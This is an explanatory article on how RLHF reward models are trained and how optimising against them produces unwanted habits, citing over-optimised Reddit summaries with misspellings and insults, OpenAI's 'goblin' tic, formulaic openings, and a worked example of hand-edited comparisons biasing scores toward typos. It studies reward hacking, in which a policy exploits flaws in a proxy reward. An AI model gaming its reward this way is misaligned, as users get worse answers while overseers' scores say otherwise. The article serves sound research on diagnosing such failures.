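# Reward models that prefer spelling errors, and how optimisation turns that preference into a habit

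## How a reward model is trained and used

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number that estimates how much people would like the answer. Developers train it on records of people choosing between two answers to the same prompt. They then use its scores to train a language model further, so that it produces higher-scoring answers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as now part of a broader set of methods. Developers teach a model the question-and-answer format from worked examples, use RLHF and related methods to shape style and preferences that are hard to quantify, and use a separate kind of reinforcement learning for tasks whose answers a program can check.

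People who rate answers generally dislike spelling errors. A reward model trained on their choices can still give high scores to text that contains them, and a language model trained on those scores can begin to misspell. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports an early case from OpenAI's work on summaries of Reddit posts. The grading instructions described a coherent summary as easy to understand and "free of English errors", though they ranked understanding above grammar. Yet a language model trained very hard towards high scores wrote summaries containing "postponees" and "thoghtwise", and all eight published samples from it contain some form of "thoght". The samples are also abusive, repetitive and full of question marks, so they don't show that the misspellings earned the high scores.

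### Two completions and a choice

A *completion* is the text a language model or a person writes in response to a prompt. A *comparison* is a record of which of two completions to the same prompt someone judged better.

Stiennon and colleagues published a comparison task that starts from a post about fleas. The poster, a vet's assistant, has tried nearly every treatment. Only a product called Comfortis has worked, but the poster has read that some dogs react badly to it. According to completion A, fleas are becoming resistant to most products, including Comfortis, and the poster is asking for something lasting that won't harm the dogs. According to completion B, nothing has worked, Comfortis is not a long-term solution, and the poster is asking for other people's experience or for information on Comfortis. Both completions contain an error, because the post makes clear that Comfortis does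 work.

A rater who picks B may have noticed A's false claim about resistance, liked that B keeps the question about Comfortis, or found B easier to read. The comparison doesn't record the reason. Raters in the Reddit project marked their confidence on a nine-point scale, but the training formula used only which option they chose. Lambert reports in *Lecture 8*, a 2026 course lecture, that almost everyone reduces such ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. The choices are also noisy. Raters in the project agreed with one another 72% of the time on the training data, and most comparisons went to a single rater.

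Stiennon and colleagues drew their completions, which were summaries of Reddit posts, from several versions of their own models and from the users who had written the posts, so some comparisons were between a person's summary and a model's. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the labels now usually come from human annotators, a carefully prompted language model, or both.

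### Turning choices into a score

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, whose last layer outputs a number for each of roughly 50,000 tokens (words or word fragments) that could come next. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* explains that they replace this layer with one that outputs a single number. In the standard recipe, they use the number from the last token of the completion and discard the outputs at all earlier positions.

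Training then needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one goes back to a 1952 statistical model by Bradley and Terry, and *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes it as the default for this kind of data. Write r(x, y) for the score of completion y to prompt x. The predicted probability that the first of two completions wins is

P(first wins) = σ(r(x, first) − r(x, second)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

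The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For each comparison, training tries to reduce the *pairwise loss*:

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)).

The loss is small when the preferred completion already scores well above the rejected one, and large when the order is wrong.

| Score of preferred minus score of rejected | Predicted chance that the preferred one wins | Loss |
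|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.47 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |

A gap of 1 therefore means that the higher-scored completion should win about 73% of the time. If the two flea summaries start with equal scores, the loss is 0.69, and the training step adjusts the network's weights to raise B's score relative to A's. The pressure to widen the gap is proportional to one minus the predicted probability that B wins. That difference is 0.5 at a gap of zero, 0.27 at a gap of 1, and 0.12 at a gap of 2, so comparisons that the model already predicts well change it very little.

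Small edits can produce gaps of this size. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve existing summaries and looked at how the score changed. One edit of only a few words raised the score by a full point. Another, to a summary about a smashed phone, lowered it by 0.64, which means the model predicted that raters would prefer the original about 65% of the time. Both examples come from the small edits that moved the score by more than half a point, so they aren't typical.

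The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 10 to the score of every completion to the flea post would leave every prediction and loss unchanged, a property that *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) calls shift-invariance. A score of 3 on its own therefore carries no information about quality. Stiennon and colleagues chose a zero point by shifting their scores so that the Reddit users' own summaries averaged 0. The training data do constrain the size of the gaps, because doubling every gap changes the predicted probabilities and therefore how well they fit the data.

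The loss also doesn't account for why a completion won. It only rewards predicting the choice correctly. A rater who dislikes misspellings but dislikes false statements more may pick an accurate summary with a typo over an inaccurate one without. That comparison counts equally in favour of accuracy and of the typo. The rater's dislike of typos enters the data only through pairs where it decides the choice. The formula implies that if such pairs are scarce, and typos are more common among the winners for some unrelated reason (for example, people typed the winners and a model generated the losers), then scoring misspelled text higher lowers the loss. Whether this explains a particular reward model's preference depends on the comparisons used to train it.

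### Using the score to train the policy

The *policy* is the language model being trained to get high scores. The *reference model* is a frozen copy of the policy, made before this training begins. In the Reddit project, both started as a model already trained to imitate human-written summaries.

The policy writes a summary of the flea post, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that completions with better-than-expected scores become more probable and the others less so. Stiennon and colleagues gave each summary one score, after it was finished. A summary that is accurate, well organised and misspelled therefore gets a single number for all three properties, just as it got a single verdict from the rater.

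Developers don't usually maximise the score alone. The quantity that the policy maximises for each completion is

score − β × log(policy probability / reference probability).

The second part is a penalty that grows as the policy becomes more likely than the reference model to write a given completion. It equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, multiplied by a weight, β (beta). Suppose a flea summary scores 2 and the policy is ten times as likely to write it as the reference model is. The logarithm of 10 is about 2.3. With β at 0.05, the value in the main Reddit runs, the penalty is 0.12 and the net reward is 1.88. With β at 0.35, the value in an earlier run, the penalty is 0.81 and the net reward is 1.19.

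The average of the logarithm in this formula over the policy's completions is the *KL divergence* between the policy and the reference model, which measures how far the policy's distribution over completions has moved. It is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) presents the averaged version, expected score minus a coefficient times the KL divergence, as the standard objective. The smaller β is, the further the policy can move from its starting point. Three of the runs by Stiennon and colleagues used the same reward model and starting point but different values of β. The policy ended at a KL divergence of 3.8 with β at 0.10, 9.4 with β at 0.07, and 19.0 with β at 0.05.

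Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its completions similar to those on which the reward model was trained. The penalty does not measure quality. It is large for a string like "thoghtwise" because the reference model would hardly ever write it, and it is large for a correct but unusual word for the same reason. If a misspelling raises the score by more than the penalty subtracts, training still favours the misspelling, so a small gain in score can turn a rare error into a frequent one.

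*Best-of-n* optimises against a reward model without training a policy, by drawing n completions from a language model and keeping the one with the highest score. It uses only the ranking of the scores, so stretching or shifting them doesn't change which completion is kept. Its KL divergence from the original model is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.2 for n = 8, 3.2 for n = 64 and 5.2 for n = 512. Stiennon and colleagues found that, at the same average score, human raters judged the outputs of best-of-n and reinforcement learning to be similar in quality, although reinforcement learning had moved further from the reference model to reach that score.

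Direct preference methods learn from the same comparisons without a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). These methods adjust the probabilities that the policy assigns to the preferred and rejected completions, so the same flaws in the comparisons can still reach the policy. Lambert's *Lecture 9* names several open training recipes that use DPO, including Tülu 3 and Olmo 3.

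### The score and the quality people want

Developers want a model whose answers are good for the people who use it, but the reward model's score measures this only indirectly. In *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, an invited conference talk, Schulman (2023) described RLHF as a series of approximations, each built on the last, and warned that every added step may move the outcome further from what the developers wanted. The first approximation is already rough because, as *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) points out, a small group of labellers stands in for all the eventual users. The reward model then approximates the labellers' preferences from a limited number of choices, and the policy is only as good as what it learns from that approximation.

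Ordinary accuracy figures can understate how far a reward model departs from human judgement. On summaries from one of their imitation-trained models, Stiennon and colleagues' final 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with labellers 70.8% of the time, while labellers agreed with each other 68.6% of the time. By that measure, the reward model was as good a judge as another person. But the measurement used summaries typical of an unoptimised model, and optimisation moves the policy away from writing such summaries.

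*Over-optimisation* means raising the reward model's score past the point where real quality begins to fall. To test for it, Stiennon and colleagues used different values of β to train a range of policies against an earlier, smaller reward model, then asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with the Reddit users' own. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, labellers preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries. The misspelled samples come from a policy at the far end of this range, with a KL divergence of 250. The project's final policies had KL divergences of 14 and 18, and labellers preferred their summaries to the human-written ones.

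This differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert attributes the failure to the measure itself. An over-optimised policy has become better at earning a high score from the reward model, and it would also score well on new prompts. Testing it on new posts with the same reward model would therefore not reveal the problem, and it took human readers to find that the summaries had become worse.

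## Spelling errors and other unwanted habits seen in trained models

### The over-optimised Reddit summaries

Stiennon and colleagues published eight summaries from the policy with a KL divergence of 250, each beside the Reddit user's own summary. In one post, a fridge broke a month ago and the landlord still hasn't repaired it. The policy's summary begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" The rest includes a claim of harm to the lease "both financially and relationally thoght wise?", an insult about the landlord's behaviour, and the closing words "please pls halp".

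The other seven follow nearly the same pattern. Someone is stubborn or unreasonable despite an attempt at compromise, this is "negatively effecting" (for "affecting") some part of life, and the writer wants it to change.

| Feature | Samples, out of eight |
|---|---|
| "thoghtwise" or "thoght wise" | 8 |
| "effecting" for "affecting" | 8 |
| Three question marks in a row | 8 |
| The insult "dumbass" | 8 |
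| Ending in "pls", "pls help" or "pls halp" | 8 |
| The phrase "want change this dumbass" | 7 |
| "halp" | 5 |
| "postponees" | 4 |
| A dropped final g ("gettin", "talkin") | 2 |

Only "thoght" and "postponees" look like plain spelling mistakes. "Halp" is a common joke spelling online, and people drop a final g when they type casually. The same policy spells "academically", "insistently", "obsessively" and "cohabitation" correctly, so it has learned a few specific wrong spellings but otherwise spells well. Someone checking a model for this fault should therefore look for the same wrong word in answers to unrelated prompts, because an overall error rate could miss the habit while it is still uncommon.

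Stiennon and colleagues call these summaries long, low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies, but think they still reflect the rough gist of the posts. That is fair for the summaries about the fridge and about a roommate who secretly charges a guest rent, but it overstates the accuracy of others. One user left a password saved on a work computer, and their replacement now watches Netflix all day. In the policy's summary, an employee "postponees replacement citing personal reasons". Another user, laid off almost a year ago and deep in debt, asks how to find the motivation to look for work. The policy describes this user as a "kid" with a "selfish/lazy attitude".

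### Where the misspellings could have come from

One possible explanation is the Reddit users' own writing. The reward model behind these samples was trained on 47,145 comparisons, and just over half of them (23,689) compared a user's summary with a model's. The users' summaries probably won most of these, since even a later imitation-trained model with about 13 billion parameters beat them only 43% of the time. If the users also misspelled words more often than the models did, training would have favoured misspelled text.

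Nobody has established that last condition. The models learned to summarise by imitating the same users, so they should have picked up some of the same spelling habits, which would weaken the link between misspelling and winning comparisons. The eight user summaries printed beside the samples contain only mild errors. One has "shes" and "hes", another has words in the wrong order, and none contains "thoght", "pls" or "halp". Eight summaries are far too few to judge by, but the project released 64,832 comparisons, so anyone could count the errors on each side.

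Labellers could also have preferred informal writing because it fit their instructions, which were to judge whether a summary served the same purpose as the post and, last on a list of six considerations, whether it matched the post's style. About two-thirds of the posts concerned relationships, and many posters wanted advice, so a chatty summary that ends by asking for help fits those instructions. The project's successful policies wrote this way too. One summary of a post about a first date ends "I'm a bit nervous and excited. Thanks!" Another begins "Been casually seeing girl for 3 weeks" and closes by asking whether the two are "bf/gf". A labeller gave that one 7 out of 7 on all four scales, including coherence, whose instructions mention English errors. The abbreviations, missing articles and pleas for help in the over-optimised samples look like exaggerations of something labellers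 did like. This doesn't explain the misspelling "thoght", which nothing in the instructions or these examples favours.

The length limit may help explain the samples' clipped grammar, but it should have discouraged the misspellings. Summaries had to stay under 48 tokens, and labellers valued coverage of the post's important points, so words that carried no information wasted space. None of the eight samples contains "a", "an", "the" or "I". But misspelling a word tends to use more tokens, because the tokeniser gives a common word such as "thought" a single token and splits an unfamiliar string such as "thoght" into several. "Thoghtwise" also adds nothing to any of the sentences it appears in, and three of the samples contain both "please" and "pls halp".

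Stiennon and colleagues point to the reward model's limited training data, a small number of comparisons from a narrow range of summaries. The most heavily optimised policy in that data had a KL divergence of 3.2 from the reference model, against 250 for the policy that misspells. Over a summary of about fifty tokens, a divergence of 250 means that the policy makes each token it writes about 150 times as likely, on a geometric average, as the reference model would. For one of the project's final policies, which had a divergence of 18, the factor is about 1.4. The labellers had almost certainly never judged anything like the eight samples, so the reward model had to extrapolate.

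The insults fit this explanation well. The project filtered out user summaries with certain levels of profanity before training its imitation models, and the instructions give no credit for abuse. Labellers might have given a little credit for swearing that matched a post's style, but it is hard to believe they wanted "dumbass" in every summary. If the score could be so wrong about insults, it could also be wrong about spelling, even if the comparisons showed no preference for misspelling.

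The misspellings may not have raised the reward at all. Because each summary gets a single score, a training step can raise the probability of tokens that contributed nothing to that score. If the policy settled early on a high-scoring template containing "thoght", it could have kept the misspelling along with the rest of the template. With a small enough β, the KL penalty would have done little to prevent this.

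The eight samples don't show which of these explanations is right. They come from one policy trained against one reward model, and Stiennon and colleagues printed them without scores or corrected versions. A reader can't tell whether changing "thoght" to "thought" would have lowered the score, or whether a second training run would have misspelled the same words. The project's final reward models preferred summaries with small human improvements nearly as often as people did, but the text in that test was far more ordinary. The labellers' verdicts show that heavy optimisation against the reward model used for these samples made the summaries worse, but its role in the misspellings is only suspected.

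### Goblins in ChatGPT

Later cases involve correctly spelled words that do little harm individually. In some, researchers could examine the rewards directly. The best-documented case is in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which explains why the company's models had begun to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors.

OpenAI first noticed the pattern after it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, when the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation traced much of it to a "Nerdy" personality that users could choose, which came with instructions to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response with the Nerdy personality as without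 it.

The instructions explain part of that difference, since a model told to be playful will use odd metaphors. OpenAI suspected that training had amplified the effect. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. A reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out, scoring the outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

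This comparison holds the task constant but not the rest of the answer. An answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful in other ways, and OpenAI built the reward to favour playfulness. The reward may have been higher because of the word, the surrounding style, or both. Either would make goblins more common, but only rewarding the word itself would be a flaw of the kind suspected in the Reddit reward model. OpenAI describes the source only as a "reward signal", so it is unclear whether it was a reward model trained on comparisons.

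OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but the habit also appeared without them. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion with and without the instructions. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred, and proposed a feedback loop to explain it. In this loop, a playful answer that happens to contain the word "goblin" earns a high reward, so the model uses the word more often. Developers then reuse some of the model's answers in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns by imitating examples, and the next model starts with the habit. A search of the supervised data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing the two words. It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were related tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

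OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward from training and filtered creature words from the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. The model never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction for its use in Codex not to talk about such creatures unless this is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*.

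OpenAI presents the Nerdy reward as the root cause of the goblin habit, and the evidence is much better than for the Reddit misspellings. The habit was concentrated where OpenAI had applied the reward, and the reward usually gave higher scores to responses that showed it. A decisive test would train the same model with and without the reward, but OpenAI describes no such test. The evidence that the habit spread to other settings is the parallel rise in mentions and the creature words in the supervised data. This is weaker than the evidence that the reward encouraged goblins within the Nerdy personality.

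### Answers that begin with "Unfortunately"

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained language models of many sizes against reward models, then used GPT-4o to check batches of answers for strange text, such as repeated tokens, and for formulaic style. Their smallest Qwen model, with 0.6 billion parameters, began nearly all its answers with "Unfortunately", followed by "I must inform you" or "I must disclose", and later "However". The Llama models had milder habits, including starting with "Certainly" and ending with an offer of more information.

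Many of the formulaic Qwen answers were truthful. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a stylistic shortcut that earned high rewards whatever the content. GPT-4o's review established that the pattern existed but didn't measure how much reward the opening earned, so the reward is only a suspected cause.

The opening could have arisen in other ways. The training prompts gave the models sensitive facts that they could disclose or hide. "Unfortunately, I must inform you" is a natural way to start disclosing bad news, so the phrase may have been more common in honest answers in the training data. The models also learned to imitate the preferred answers before reinforcement learning and could have picked up the phrase then. Counting how often the opening appears before and after reinforcement learning would show which stage made it common. Scoring the same answers with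 and without the opening would show whether the reward model favoured it.

### "Rather than" in research papers

Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, came closer to that second test, for a habit of phrasing. They studied how papers on natural language processing (NLP) use antithesis, which makes a claim by contrasting it with something rejected. The phrase "rather than" appeared 0.13 times per thousand words in 2019 papers and 0.99 times in 2026 papers. They also had OpenAI models write papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-6-sol used the phrase in every paper, at up to 2.24 times per thousand words in first drafts. The older GPT-4o used it no more often than the human-written papers from 2019 did.

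OpenAI's preference data are not public, so Zamaraeva and colleagues looked for a cause in four open datasets of comparisons. They estimated how the presence of "rather than" changed the odds that a response won, after adjusting for length, which raters also favour. The phrase multiplied the odds by 1.37 and 1.24 in the two datasets with human raters, and by 1.09 and 0.99 in the two judged by a language model. These are correlations, and raters may have favoured responses containing the phrase because they were more precise or better argued.

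Their more controlled experiment used four open reward models to score three versions of each of 424 sentences from real papers. One version kept the "rather than" clause, another deleted it, and a third replaced it with a clause of the same length that contained no contrast. All four models scored the original higher than the deleted version, but more than half of that gain came from having any clause there. The original still beat the replacement by an average of 0.26 to 1.13 points, depending on the model, which corresponds to predicted win rates of about 56% to 76% under the Bradley–Terry formula.

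This is direct evidence that reward models can favour the wording that writers now overuse. The replacement clause changes the content as well as the form, so the test doesn't quite isolate antithesis, and all four reward models belong to one family. Two of the researchers also labelled uses of the phrase as annoying or legitimate, without seeing where each came from. Using one researcher's labels, three of the four reward models gave significantly more credit to annoying clauses than to legitimate ones of similar length, but the other's labels showed no such difference.

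The one test of whether a reward model's preference becomes a habit in the trained policy found no evidence that it does. Zamaraeva and colleagues generated papers with Tülu 3 8B, an open model whose developers released versions from successive stages of training. Its preference data slightly favour "rather than", with odds of 1.09. In papers based on 2026 abstracts, the model used the phrase 0.44 times per thousand words after supervised fine-tuning, 0.22 times after preference training and 0.21 times at the end of training. The counts are small and each figure comes from a single set of generated papers, so the apparent fall may be noise, but there is no sign of a rise. Tülu 3 learned directly from the preference data through DPO, so this result doesn't test optimisation against a separate reward model.

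Instructions may also lead models to use "rather than" more often. In one of the four datasets, the developers had randomly assigned each response a principle for the model to follow. Telling a model to be honest, compared with telling it to be helpful, multiplied the odds of "rather than" by 1.15. The models dated from 2023 and the effect was small, but it suggests that a model may use contrasts to appear careful. Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that the habit is a side effect of training on pairwise preferences, caused by the data and objectives of commercial models. They describe their evidence as indirect, so the rewards used to train those models are only a possible cause.

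Their conjecture also suggests why raters might fail to stop such a habit. The two annotators found only 11.5% and 8.3% of the uses in 2026 papers annoying, but the median paper contained six uses. If each use has an independent 11.5% chance of annoying a reader, the chance that at least one of six will is 1 − 0.885⁶, or about 52%. A rater comparing two short answers may see the phrase only once, find it careful, and have no way to record how irritating it would be the sixth time. OpenAI likewise remarks that a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming. In the Reddit project, a labeller judging one pair of summaries might have forgiven a "pls halp", and would have had to read summaries of several unrelated posts to discover that the policy ended most of them that way.

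## Collecting comparisons when one answer has been improved by hand

Developers can have a person rewrite or edit one of the model's answers and record the new version as better than the original, so nobody has to choose between two answers. This *hand-written improvement* gives the reward model an example better than what the policy produced. But the preferred answer is then always the text that a person typed, and people make typing errors that language models seldom make. If nobody corrects those errors, the reward model can lower its training loss by scoring misspelled text higher.

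A search found no first-hand report of a reward model learning to favour misspellings this way. The mechanism is therefore inferred from how the training works, and the evidence for it comes from related cases.

### What hand-written improvements add

Developers usually want raters to compare answers from the model they are training. Lambert counts this need as one of the two main challenges of preference data. But two samples from the same model may both be poor. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) add in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* that the samples may differ in several ways at once, and that annotators usually have no way to reject both. An editor can write a better answer than either sample.

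Editing is also easier for people than writing from scratch. Interconnects' *Specifying objectives in RLHF*, a newsletter report on Schulman's 2023 talk, quotes him as saying that people find it harder to write a well-considered answer than to compare two. In *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave another reason to start from the model's own text. He said that even excellent human writing is hard for a model to fit perfectly, so a developer who wasn't using reinforcement learning would want several rounds in which people edit the model's outputs. He was describing supervised fine-tuning, but each edit could also be paired with its original and used as a comparison.

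Chakrabarty and colleagues trained reward models on pairs of this kind. Professionals edited 1,282 paragraphs of fiction and non-fiction that language models had written, and the edited version was always recorded as better. A thousand of these paragraphs were used for training. The reward models reached 74% accuracy on a benchmark of 4,729 judgements of writing quality, on which leading general-purpose language models barely beat chance.

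Nine experienced writers then judged text that models had both written and revised. Their preferences matched those of the best reward model 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when the scores differed by more than a point. No person had typed any of this text, so the match can't come from distinguishing typed text from generated text. It could still partly reflect a preference for model text that resembles human writing.

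Meta included edited responses in the preference data for Llama 3, its 2024 family of open models. Some prompts had three responses, with the edited one ranked first, the chosen one second and the rejected one third. Splitting such a ranking into pairs gives one comparison between two unedited samples and two in which the edited response is preferred.

### What an automatic label records

"The edit beats the original" and "the typed text beats the generated text" describe exactly the same pairs, so the labels fit both equally well. Developers don't tell the reward model which text a person typed, but the text itself contains clues.

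*Beemo* (Artemova, Lucas and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence that a person's edits leave clues in the wording of an answer. The researchers collected 2,187 answers from ten language models, had experts edit them, and tested 33 configurations of software for detecting machine-generated text. The experts' edits evaded detection, while versions edited by another language model were unlikely to pass as human. A reward model could therefore learn to tell a person's edits from a model's text. Spelling errors would be an especially informative clue, because model text contains so few.

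*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) cites work that traces reliance on an irrelevant feature to two properties of the data: preferred answers have the feature more often than rejected ones, and the feature correlates with real quality. Automatically labelling the edited answer as preferred can create both, because the preferred answers then contain more typing errors than the rejected ones, and the errors tend to appear in text that someone has improved.

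The closest documented analogue is in machine translation, where *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (2022) describes a reward learned from translations in which people had marked major and minor errors. The word "conduct" made up only 0.01% of the tokens, and about 95% of its occurrences were labelled "no error". A translation model trained against this reward began to insert "conduct" where it was incorrect and nonsensical.

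The 95% explains less if the figure for other words was similar, and most of those were probably correct too. Other training runs favoured other tokens, so chance seems to have helped decide which word the model overused. The reward also scored each token separately, which makes a single favoured word easier to exploit than it would be if the whole answer got one score. Still, the case shows an accident in human annotations passing through a learned reward into a model's writing, although it involved neither edits nor misspellings.

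The bias also depends on who supplies the labels and the edits. Schulman told Patel that people hired to label data may paste the task into their favourite chatbot and copy back the result. An "edit" made that way would contain few typing errors, so errors would be a weaker clue to which text won. A language model acting as the judge could even reverse the bias, because if it favours generated text, typing errors will appear more often in the losing texts. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that such judges did particularly badly on pairs of human and model text, and they give an example in which one rated its own paragraph above a passage by the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux.

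### A worked example with 10,000 comparisons

A hypothetical dataset contains 10,000 comparisons. In 2,000 of them, a hand-edited answer automatically beats its original. In the other 8,000, a rater chooses between two model samples. Spelling errors occur in 15% of edits and 1% of model texts, independently in the two texts being compared. When only one of two model samples has an error, raters choose the clean one 70% of the time. These rates are invented for illustration.

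A pair provides information about spelling only if exactly one of its texts has an error. Of the 2,000 pairs with an edited answer, 297 have an error only in the edit (2,000 × 0.15 × 0.99) and 17 have one only in the original (2,000 × 0.01 × 0.85). Of the 8,000 pairs of model samples, about 158 have an error in exactly one text (8,000 × 2 × 0.01 × 0.99).

| Comparison | Pairs | Only one text has an error | That text wins | That text loses |
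|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit against original | 2,000 | 314 | 297 | 17 |
| Two model samples | 8,000 | 158 | 48 | 111 |
| All | 10,000 | 472 | 345 | 128 |

(Rounding makes some rows differ by one.) Suppose that spelling is the only feature the reward model can use, so that an error adds a fixed weight w to a text's score. The pairwise loss from the informative pairs is then

−345 log σ(w) − 128 log σ(−w).

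This is smallest when σ(w) equals the share of pairs that the misspelled text won, 73%, which gives w = log(345/128), or about +0.99. An error therefore raises the score by about one point, even though raters usually preferred the text without the error in the 8,000 comparisons they judged. Fitting the weight to those comparisons alone would give log(30/70), or about −0.85.

Edits have so much influence because they often contain errors. They make up a fifth of the comparisons but two-thirds of the pairs in which only one answer has an error. The misspelled answer wins in 15% of edit pairs and loses in 1%, so an edit pair adds an average of 0.14 net wins for misspelled text. A pair of model samples adds an average of only 0.008 net losses, because just 2% of these pairs have an error on one side and raters don't always prefer the other answer. One edit therefore cancels about 18 ordinary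 comparisons, and the weight on errors becomes positive once edits make up more than about 5.4% of the data.

The result also depends on the invented error rate. With 2,000 edits, the weight is −0.40 if 2% of them contain an error and +0.12 if 5% do, changing sign at about 4.2%. Careful proofreading could therefore leave the reward model disliking errors, as raters intended, though less strongly than if it had learned only from the raters' own choices.

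Reward models can penalise misspelling. *RATE* (2024) describes a test in which researchers inserted typos into 30% of the words in some film reviews, and a reward model scored these reviews lower than corrected versions. Text with that many errors is tiresome to read, so the test is weak evidence of how a reward model would score an otherwise better answer with one misspelling.

### How little biased data can matter

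The example assumes that a reward model will pick up a feature that decides only a few hundred comparisons. *From Lists to Emojis* tested this for lists and bold text. For each format, the researchers removed the comparisons containing it from a set of about 71,600. They then added a small number of pairs in which the preferred response used the format and the rejected one was the same response without it. After training, they measured how often the reward model preferred the formatted version in 200 new pairs that differed only in that format.

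| Biased pairs added | Preference for lists | Preference for bold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

Adding 0.14%, which is at most 100 pairs, raised the win rate of lists from about 50% to more than 70%. The preference for bold text grew slowly at first and then jumped. The reward model mildly favoured bold even when the comparisons contained no bold text, so some of that preference must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from the language model it was built on.

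These conditions favoured the bias. Each added pair differed only in formatting, so nothing else could explain the label, and the researchers had removed any comparisons that might have taught the opposite. In a real edit, a typing error comes with other changes that could explain why the edit won. Ordinary comparisons also provide some evidence against errors, but not much if model text contains almost no errors. In the worked example, only 158 of 8,000 ordinary comparisons provide such evidence.

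### When the reward model can recognise the improvement

A real reward model responds to much more than spelling. It may detect that an edit answers the question better or removes a false claim, and then it relies less on the typing error to predict the winner. Training on a comparison that the model already predicts well changes it very little, so an edit that it already scores higher has little effect on the spelling weight.

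We can include this in the worked example by giving each edited answer a lead of v points for reasons other than spelling. The best-fitting spelling weight then changes as follows.

| Lead from other features (v) | Predicted chance that the edit wins, with spelling equal | Fitted weight on an error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | +0.99 |
| 1 | 73% | +0.46 |
| 2 | 88% | +0.02 |
| 3 | 95% | −0.33 |
| 4 | 98% | −0.58 |

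When the edited answer leads by about two points, the reward model becomes neutral about spelling. With a larger lead, it learns the raters' dislike of errors. Because the edited answer always wins, training can keep reducing the loss by widening the lead. If this continued indefinitely, the spelling weight would approach −0.85, but in practice training ends sooner. Stiennon and colleagues trained their reward models for a single pass through the data, and *From Lists to Emojis* also used a single pass.

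The edited answer's lead may also come from something other than quality. A reward model could recognise edits by their punctuation, length or lack of stock phrases. It could then learn to penalise misspellings while still preferring text that looks as if a person typed it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gathers published evidence that reward models typically rely on several correlated surface features at once, each carrying some information about quality. A reward model that passes a spelling test could therefore still have learned to score answers by whether a person seems to have written them.

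An experiment with corrupted labels supports the idea that surface features matter more when a reward model has little information about quality. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports on reward models trained after a random share of the preferred and rejected labels had been swapped. The correlation between a response's length and its score was 0.16 with clean labels and 0.39 when half of the labels were swapped, which left them with no information. The paper writes one figure as r and the other as ρ, so they may be different kinds of correlation. Random labels can't teach a model that longer responses are better, so the dependence on length must have come from the starting model or the training process. The experiment therefore doesn't show a reward model learning a surface feature from its labels.

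In the same experiment, swapping 16.3% of the labels halved the average gap between preferred and rejected scores for a model with 86 million parameters. For a model with 2 billion parameters, halving the gap took swapping 32.6%. Greater capacity may make a reward model more robust to swapped labels, although the two models also differed in architecture.

### What expert editors change

The size of the lead and the number of typing errors depend on what the editors do. Artemova and colleagues employed 25 annotators and two lead editors, all native English speakers with experience in editing model text. The annotators checked facts where necessary, removed invented content, improved style and coherence, and proofread the result. They could skip an answer that needed no changes or too many. The lead editors then checked every submission.

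In a survey about what they look for, 14 of the editors mentioned awkward passive constructions, repetition, odd openings, inconsistent formatting and factual errors. They also double-check grammar and spelling, and finish by reading the text through, sometimes aloud. A process this careful would probably leave errors in far fewer than 15% of edits, though a rushed project without lead editors might not achieve that.

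The risk of error also grows with the amount of typing. The guidelines for Beemo recommended changing 20% to 40% of a response, but the average edit changed 70%, and editors said that rewriting whole sections could work better than repairing them. If an editor types 100 new words, a 15% chance of leaving at least one error uncorrected corresponds to about one error per 600 words. The 4.2% chance at which the example's weight changes sign corresponds to about one per 2,300.

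The editors also shortened the answers, on average from 216 tokens to 184 overall and from 143 to 98 for summaries. An automatic label would reward this brevity along with their other changes. That might be welcome, given how often reward models favour long answers, but only if the reward model can distinguish a tightened summary from an incomplete one.

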